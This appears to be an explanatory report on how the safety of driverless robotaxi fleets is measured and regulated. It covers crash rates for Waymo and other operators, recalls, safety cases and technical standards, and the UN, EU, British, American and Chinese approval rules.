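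Understanding AI also looked at these companies' crash reports for August 2025 to mid-March 2026, including crashes with a safety driver on board. Amazon's Zoox had five crashes with alleged injuries. Human drivers would have five injury crashes in about 1.3 million miles by Waymo's average baseline, and Waymo's cars would have five in about 7.5 million. Without Zoox's mileage, nobody can tell whether its cars are worse than human drivers or as good as Waymo's.

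Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March. At the same human baseline, a fleet would have to drive about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show with 95 percent confidence that it was safer than human drivers. Tesla also redacts its crash descriptions, so researchers can't judge how each crash happened. May Mobility, which runs small services in several cities, reported two injury crashes. In one, the safety driver fell asleep with his hand on the steering wheel, which prevented the system from steering, and the car hit a fire hydrant.

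Cruise's record is a reason to assess robotaxi companies separately. In October 2023 another car threw a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which stopped on top of her and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise ended its driverless service that month. In the IIHS data, 35 percent of Cruise's reported incidents were possibly police-reportable, compared with 18 percent of Waymo's. The higher percentage doesn't show that Cruise crashed more often per mile, since a company that had few minor collisions would also have a high percentage.

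*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars with that for human drivers, to work around the missing mileage. This can show that rear-end crashes, for example, make up an unusually large share of a company's crashes. But that share can be large either because rear-end crashes are common or because other crashes are rare, so the mix cannot replace a crash rate. The comparison must also account for differences in how companies record driverless operation, and for empty cars and tow trucks.

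Baidu's Apollo Go is the only other fleet with a mileage close to Waymo's. It announced in February 2026 that it had driven over 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data. Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors also remove people's posts about crashes. In early April, Apollo Go's cars stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and seem to have caused several crashes. Those crashes might barely change a rate averaged over 118 million miles, even though one failure had affected cars across the city.

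### Failures that crash rates miss

A fleet with a low crash rate can still have a serious defect if the defect seldom leads to a crash. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars drove past stopped school buses. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that more incidents followed the recall. If a fleet illegally passed 100 stopped buses a year and one pass in 1,000 injured a child (both numbers are invented), the fault would add an average of 0.1 injury crashes a year. At its recent pace of about 4 million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would have around 140 injury crashes a year from all causes, so nobody could detect the fault from the total.

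In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow down but fail to stop for standing water on faster roads, as one had already done on a flooded road. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* cites NHTSA's warning that a vehicle can lose control in such water, and the agency's estimate that all the recalled vehicles had the defect. Unlike one driver's bad judgement about a flood, a defect in shared software is typically present in every car that runs it.

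Another recall, of nearly 4,000 vehicles, followed in June. Waymo's cars had driven past closed ramps into construction sites several times, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026). Koopman's proposed conditions would make an unresolved defect of this kind disqualifying, however good the fleet's average was.

An investigation can also begin with a single crash. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old child near a school in Santa Monica, California, at drop-off time and caused minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which examines major accidents, opened its own. Waymo replied that its car had braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour, faster than a human could have done. This addresses how the car reacted, but not whether it should have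 been going slower before it detected the child. The speed limit was 25 miles per hour, but a 15-mile-per-hour school zone began 40 feet away. Crash statistics count the case as one minor injury among 183.

Stopping in the wrong place is a more common problem. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not approved for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco, where it stopped in the right-hand lane just after an entrance ramp. More than two minutes later, an SUV trying to get round it collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo explains on its page that its comparison includes crashes in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo, but excludes those in which nothing touches the Waymo, such as this one, because police records don't count untouched vehicles either.

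That rule is consistent, because the statistics would also leave out a human driver who caused such a crash. But it excludes a kind of harm that a cautious robotaxi may be especially likely to cause. In March 2026, according to a passenger, a Waymo reached the edge of its service area in Miami and stopped across a freeway ramp for 45 minutes while other cars swerved around it. Waymo responded that the event "did not meet our standard for operational excellence" and that it learns quickly from such cases.

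Moving again after a collision can be dangerous, as the Cruise crash showed, but so can staying still. In November 2025, a Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, stayed on a teenager's foot for over eight minutes after he got out of the moving car. His foot was not broken. A rule that always kept the car still after a collision would have stopped the injury in the Cruise crash from getting worse, but it would have prolonged the teenager's.

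Driverless cars have also obstructed emergency crews. After a fatal gas explosion at an apartment building in Dallas, an empty Waymo blocked the road, and a deputy constable had to get in and drive it away. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) describes the body camera video. Hawkins reports that a Waymo also blocked an ambulance in Austin. Waymo's crash rates do not include any harm from such delays.

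People also drive into floodwater, pass school buses and get in the way of ambulances. Police crash records don't show how often they do so per mile, so we can't use these records to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers on these errors. NHTSA can act on a defect without that comparison, and Waymo issued the recalls despite its low crash rate.

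## How regulators and standards decide without a benchmark

A recall deals with a defect after it has appeared on the road, but someone must first decide whether the vehicle may carry passengers. Under European and United Nations rules, the company writes an argument that its vehicle is safe, and an authority decides whether to accept it. In the United States, no federal authority has to approve how a vehicle drives before it goes into use.

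### How a safety case works

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. The main claim is usually that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk within its operational design domain. The company divides this into smaller claims until engineers can support each one with tests or data. The arguments are the reasons why the evidence supports the smaller claims and why those claims together support the main one.

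In an invented example, one small claim is that a car driving at 30 miles per hour at night can stop for any pedestrian who comes into view at least 30 metres ahead. The argument rests on the stopping distance

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t$ the response time and $b$ the braking. At 13.4 metres per second, with a response time of half a second and braking of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 22 metres. The evidence consists of brake tests, measurements of the software's response time, and 3,000 trials in which the sensors detected a person in dark clothes at 30 metres every time.

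A good reviewer looks for gaps in such an argument. On a wet road, where the car might brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 29 metres to stop, with almost no margin. The 3,000 trials show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the sensors miss at most about one person in 1,000. The claim also doesn't cover a child who steps out from behind a van 12 metres away, so the company needs another claim, perhaps that the car slows down beside parked vehicles.

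The type of evidence depends on the legal requirement, as Op den Camp and de Gelder show with an earlier UN regulation. Among their examples, only a specific requirement, such as a minimum following distance, works like a benchmark, because the company can submit a table of tests that the car passed or failed. The rule against foreseeable and preventable collisions requires statistics on which situations are foreseeable and an argument about which crashes a competent driver could prevent. The regulation also has "soft" requirements, such as keeping the car steady in its lane to avoid confusing others. It provides no measure for these, so the company describes how the car behaves and the authority can make spot checks.

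Authorities can make their decisions more uniform by publishing a list of "acceptable means of compliance", which are optional procedures that they accept as meeting a rule. A company may use a different method if it demonstrates equivalent safety, and the authority can then add that method to the list. Common tests might gradually develop this way.

### What the technical standards require

Companies build much of their evidence by following technical standards. Under ISO 26262, engineers list possible malfunctions and rate each by the severity of the harm, how often the car is in situations where the malfunction matters, and how easily people could control the outcome. The ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous work. Salako and Muhammad point out that the standard also requires evidence about each unit of software, including written safety requirements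 and tests. The standard includes suggested numerical targets for random hardware failures, the strictest being fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours, but it has no such target for mistakes in software.

Under ISO 21448, engineers look for conditions that make a correctly working car drive badly, such as low sun or an oddly shaped lorry, and reduce the risk from each. They must also search for dangerous situations that nobody has listed yet. The company chooses its own acceptance criteria and validation targets.

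ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both standards to artificial intelligence, for example by covering the quality of a neural network's training data. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance on designing, testing and monitoring Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles as a whole.

UL 4600 is about the safety case itself. It gives long lists of topics and common mistakes that the case has to address, and it requires an independent assessment. The company also has to choose indicators that will show after release whether its assumptions were wrong. If the case assumes that the car rarely meets a flooded road, for instance, the company should count how often that happens. UL 4600 sets no pass mark for driving and doesn't require particular road tests.

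### Why compliance doesn't produce a score

Two companies can follow all five standards and accept very different risks. Suppose both operate in San Francisco. Company A promises at most half as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers. It uses Waymo's human baseline for the city, so its limit is 3.4 injury crashes per million miles. Company B promises only to match human drivers, but its limit is lower, at 1.3, because it uses the IIHS baseline.

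An assessor could reasonably approve both safety cases, because each company could defend its baseline. The assessor checks whether the company justified its criterion and followed the procedure, so the two certificates would look the same even though one fleet could have over twice as many injury crashes as the other.

Compliance is still useful. A company that never analysed its brakes for malfunctions would be hard to trust, however good its simulation results were. But there seem to be no data on how much following one of these standards reduces a company's crash rate, so nobody can use compliance to estimate crashes per mile.

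### Waymo's release criteria

Companies also have to decide when each new software version is ready. Waymo's 2025 paper *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, by Favarò and colleagues, sets out the twelve criteria the company uses to approve a release. They include engineering criteria, such as system safety and cybersecurity, and driving criteria, such as how well the software avoids collisions in staged conflicts and how many collisions Waymo predicts after release. One criterion covers cars that get stuck or hold up traffic.

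The method is closer to Koopman's list of conditions than to a single score, since a low predicted crash rate can't make up for weak cybersecurity. It is also practical because Waymo can apply it to every release without first driving hundreds of millions of miles.

However, the paper doesn't give the values a release has to reach. Outsiders know that Waymo predicts collisions, but not whether its limit is half the human rate or a tenth of it, or how often a release fails the review. Waymo chooses the criteria, runs the tests and judges the results. Its low injury crash rate suggests the process works reasonably well, though good software could produce the same record under lax criteria. The versions that drove past stopped school buses had presumably been through a similar review.

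### The United Nations rules

On June 24, 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. One is Regulation No. 185 (UNECE, 2026), under a 1958 agreement for countries where an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it. The other is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement, which also includes countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

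Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft technical regulation, describes what manufacturers must do. A manufacturer needs a safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life, with regular internal and independent audits. It must also submit a safety case backed by tests and show that any simulator it used is credible. After release, it must report safety problems to the authorities. The authority may ask for demonstrations or more tests.

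The draft states its driving requirements in words, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". According to Sidley, it sets no quantitative performance requirements. The drafting group left these out deliberately. Its co-chair explained, in a session report in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

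Companies also decide for themselves how to apply the standard of the competent and careful human driver. Under a proposed amendment to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply this standard. They could compare the vehicle with a model of a driver or define the behaviour expected of a driver, and "no single approach is presumed better". They would have to allow for national differences and make sure any crash data they used was appropriate. Companies A and B could both satisfy this guidance.

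Countries that apply a regulation under the 1958 agreement generally recognise one another's approvals, so one authority's judgement of a safety case can take effect in many countries. When Switzerland asked about a paragraph on the powers of approval authorities, the United Kingdom's representative replied that the paragraph applied only to the authority granting the approval. Because authorities may judge a safety case differently, a company has a reason to apply to the most lenient one. It would have less reason to do so if approval depended on a pass/fail test, since it would make little difference which authority ran the test.

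Reports disagree about when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said they were expected to take effect in about a month, while an AI-generated summary of The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The later date is more plausible for Regulation No. 185, because countries normally have six months to object to a new regulation under the 1958 agreement. The forum adopted Regulation No. 157, its earlier rule on automated lane keeping, in June 2020, and it took effect in January 2021. If the same timetable applies, companies could not yet get approval under Regulation No. 185 in early December 2026.

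The global technical regulation doesn't bind anyone directly. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of it, and a country that decides it can't do so notifies the forum in writing and explains why.

### The European Union and Britain

The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, and the current consolidated text of the European Commission regulation dates from March 2026. A manufacturer submits its safety analysis and test results to a national approval authority, which audits the company's safety management and tests the vehicle. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The footnote's indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is the only figure for overall risk. Approval covers the vehicle, but member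 states can still regulate where and how a robotaxi service operates.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State for Transport decides whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. A company has to show that its vehicle can, and an authorised company takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The Secretary of State judges safety with the help of a Statement of Safety Principles, which the Act requires the government to write. The principles must aim to make the vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without the vehicles.

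This second aim is closer to positive risk balance, and unlike the first, it could be checked against national crash figures once enough of these vehicles are on the road. But the Act doesn't specify a crash rate or how much safer the roads should become. The government asked for evidence on the principles in 2025 and planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. The Act also requires annual public reports on how authorised vehicles perform. It makes it a crime for a company to give false or misleading safety information, which matters because the authority depends heavily on what the company tells it.

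### The United States

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. These standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but not how well software drives. A company whose vehicle has ordinary controls can therefore meet them without showing the federal government that the vehicle drives safely. Some states, including California, require permits, while others require much less. Kröger and Brettin describe the American system as voluntary self-assessment, in contrast to European type approval.

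A vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption from the equipment standards. On July 30, 2026, NHTSA granted Amazon's Zoox an exemption that allows it to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year commercially for two years. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* describes the oversight as enhanced and adaptable, but mentions no maximum crash rate for Zoox.

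The United States may eventually adopt something closer to a benchmark than the UN rules are, because federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective. In a 1972 case brought by Chrysler, a court took this to mean that a test must give identical results when repeated under identical conditions. A regulator's opinion of a safety case could hardly meet that requirement. Sidley thinks the country "almost certainly will not" turn the UN text into American regulations.

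NHTSA is instead planning tests of driving skills. Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) quotes a plan to identify "behavioral competencies" and assess them with tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". The agency also intends to find measures that predict safety outcomes for each skill. This is hard because a scenario test doesn't yield a crash rate by itself. Repeatability is also difficult, because developers can tune their software to situations that are the same for every car, while random situations may give different results from one run to the next.

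The work is at an early stage, and no proposed rule is imminent. NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million consortium called A2SCEND, run with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, to gather data and speed up the development of performance standards. A three-year project that began in the summer of 2026 would end in 2029, after the current administration leaves office. Sidley doubts that the standards will be final before then.

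NHTSA has also withdrawn AV STEP, a voluntary programme it proposed in January 2025. Independent assessors would have reviewed participating companies' safety processes, and the companies would have given the agency more data. No federal programme offers a comparable outside review.

Congress has not settled the matter either. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in February 2026, would clarify NHTSA's authority and override state bans on autonomous passenger vehicles. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*, a House committee left the Act out of a larger transport bill in the spring. In the summer, the center thought the Act was unlikely to pass in that session. The transport bill's section on autonomous lorries relies on a manufacturer-led safety case rather than a federal performance standard.

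In July 2026, Representative Kevin Mullin proposed a narrower bill that would require NHTSA to set, within two years, binding minimum standards for how autonomous vehicles deal with emergency crews. Companies that violate the standards could face civil penalties, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). San Francisco's mayor, fire chief and police chief support the bill. Earlier in July, NHTSA had written to the industry about vehicles that drove into emergency scenes or blocked ambulances, but its letter was not binding.

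### The American crash-reporting order

The main federal duty specific to autonomous vehicles is to report crashes. Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required named companies to report crashes in which automated driving was on at the time or in the 30 seconds before. NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025, and its *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) sets out the current requirements.

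A company has five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, is hit. It reports less serious crashes that cause property damage monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, the autonomous vehicle was the only vehicle involved, or the autonomous vehicle struck another vehicle or object. If a car bumps into a company's stationary robotaxi and leaves a small dent, the company no longer has to report it.

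These limits are closer to the ones human drivers follow when reporting crashes to the police, so they should make comparisons with human drivers easier. They also make it harder to compare crash counts from before and after June 2025, because a fleet's reported crashes could fall without any change in its driving. And because the order covers only crashes, it doesn't require a company to report a car that blocks a fire engine without touching anything.

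NHTSA expects 67 companies to file about 5,425 reports a year on crashes involving automated driving systems. It uses the reports to look for defects that might justify a recall. The order that requires the reports sets no acceptable number of crashes and doesn't make companies report their mileage, so NHTSA can't calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. The agency has asked for a three-year extension of its authority to collect them, and its agenda includes a plan to turn most of the order into a permanent regulation.

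### China's national standard

China helped lead the work on the UN rules and is preparing a stricter version for itself. TMTPost's *中国牵头制定的联合国自动驾驶系统全球技术法规获批发布* (June 2026) relays an announcement by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology that it had finished drafting a mandatory national standard, which was then going through approval. The standard covers the core of the UN technical regulation and adds more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, along with standard test scenarios.

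Unlike the UN rules, common scenarios would make it possible to compare vehicles. But the announcement doesn't mention a crash rate, so a pass would presumably show only that a vehicle handled the chosen situations, as with any other scenario test.

| Rules | What the company has to show | To whom | Overall risk figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | No unreasonable risk, through a safety case, audits and tests | A national approval authority | None |
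| EU regulation | No unreasonable risk, through a safety analysis, audits and tests | A national approval authority | 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, indicative only |
| British Act | That the vehicle drives itself safely and legally | The Secretary of State for Transport | None in the Act |
| US federal rules | That the equipment meets safety standards; crash reports afterwards | Self-certified; reports go to NHTSA | None |
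| China's draft standard | Detailed technical requirements and standard test scenarios | Chinese authorities | None announced |

### Arguments for and against safety cases

The best argument for a safety case is that it can use every kind of evidence. Road miles, simulation, brake tests and hardware analysis each cover something that the others miss, and no existing formula combines them. A safety case can also address problems that a crash rate leaves out, such as a blocked fire engine or a hacked control centre.

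A safety case also suits different designs. One company may rely on laser sensors and another on cameras alone. A rule that specified the sensors would exclude one of them without evidence that its car was more dangerous. With a safety case, each company can argue for its own design. This is partly why AAMVA (2026), the association of American motor vehicle administrators, supports the UN draft's focus on performance over prescriptive requirements. The car makers' international organisation, OICA, also welcomed the rules. The FIA, a federation that represents motoring clubs, is more guarded. Its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not "the definitive validation of this technology".

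The main weakness of a safety case is that the company chooses the claims and collects most of the evidence. Someone arguing that a car is safe will tend to look for support and may overlook a reason for doubt. This happened with the British Nimrod patrol aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that the people who prepared the aircraft's recently completed safety case had missed the danger. They had assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe anyway, and the work had become a paperwork exercise. An independent adviser was involved but didn't prevent these failures.

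The bad safety case shows that an outside reviewer has to be willing to search for reasons the main claim is false. That is harder for an authority with a small staff, since the company knows far more about its own software. One bad case doesn't discredit the method, though, and a fixed set of tests might have missed the same fault.

Companies usually keep the detailed evidence secret to protect their technology, so researchers can't look for mistakes that the authority missed. The public sees only that the authority approved the vehicle. Two approvals don't show which vehicle is safer, or whether either vehicle would have met the other company's criteria.

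An authority can use a safety case and a benchmark together. It could require every safety case to include a crash rate compared with the same human baseline, and let each company argue the rest in its own way. Companies A and B would then have to report comparable numbers, even if the authority never set a pass mark.

### Independent tests and compulsory mileage reports

The Michigan test is one proposal to let outsiders do more of the checking. Other proposals concern who should write the tests and what they should cover. According to the Eno Center for Transportation, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, warned against letting the A2SCEND consortium's standards replace binding federal rules made in the usual way. The concern is reasonable, because a company can ignore a voluntary standard.

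In *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, Tsipursky (2026) argues that federal tests should include situations where the ordinary rules stop applying, such as a police officer waving cars through a red light. Companies would have to show what the vehicle does when its confidence drops and exactly what a remote assistant may tell it to do. He also wants a plain-language document explaining how the vehicles behave around school buses and emergency crews. His proposal would catch many failures that crash rates miss, but he doesn't suggest how well a vehicle must perform to pass.

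Mandatory mileage reporting is a smaller step and has broader support. In Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Waymo backs the call by Teoh and colleagues for stronger reporting requirements and points out it already meets them voluntarily. Waymo risks little, since its crash rate is low and its competitors would have to reveal theirs.

A company with few miles or a poor record would have reason to oppose a rule on mileage reporting, though the competitors' silence about mileage doesn't prove that they would. Federal policy has also moved recently towards shorter forms and fewer reports. But mileage reports would add little work. If each of the 67 companies spent two hours a month on one, the total would be about 1,600 hours a year, or 8 percent of the 19,208 hours that NHTSA estimates for all its crash reporting. The changes to the order have already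 saved over three times as many hours as mileage reports would add.

Cities could also get mileage data by taxing driverless services by the mile, since they could hardly collect the tax without knowing how far the vehicles drove. A bill in Washington, D.C., would impose such a tax and allow driverless services there for the first time. At a hearing in July 2026, companies generally supported the bill but objected to the tax and to the bill's limits on the number of vehicles.
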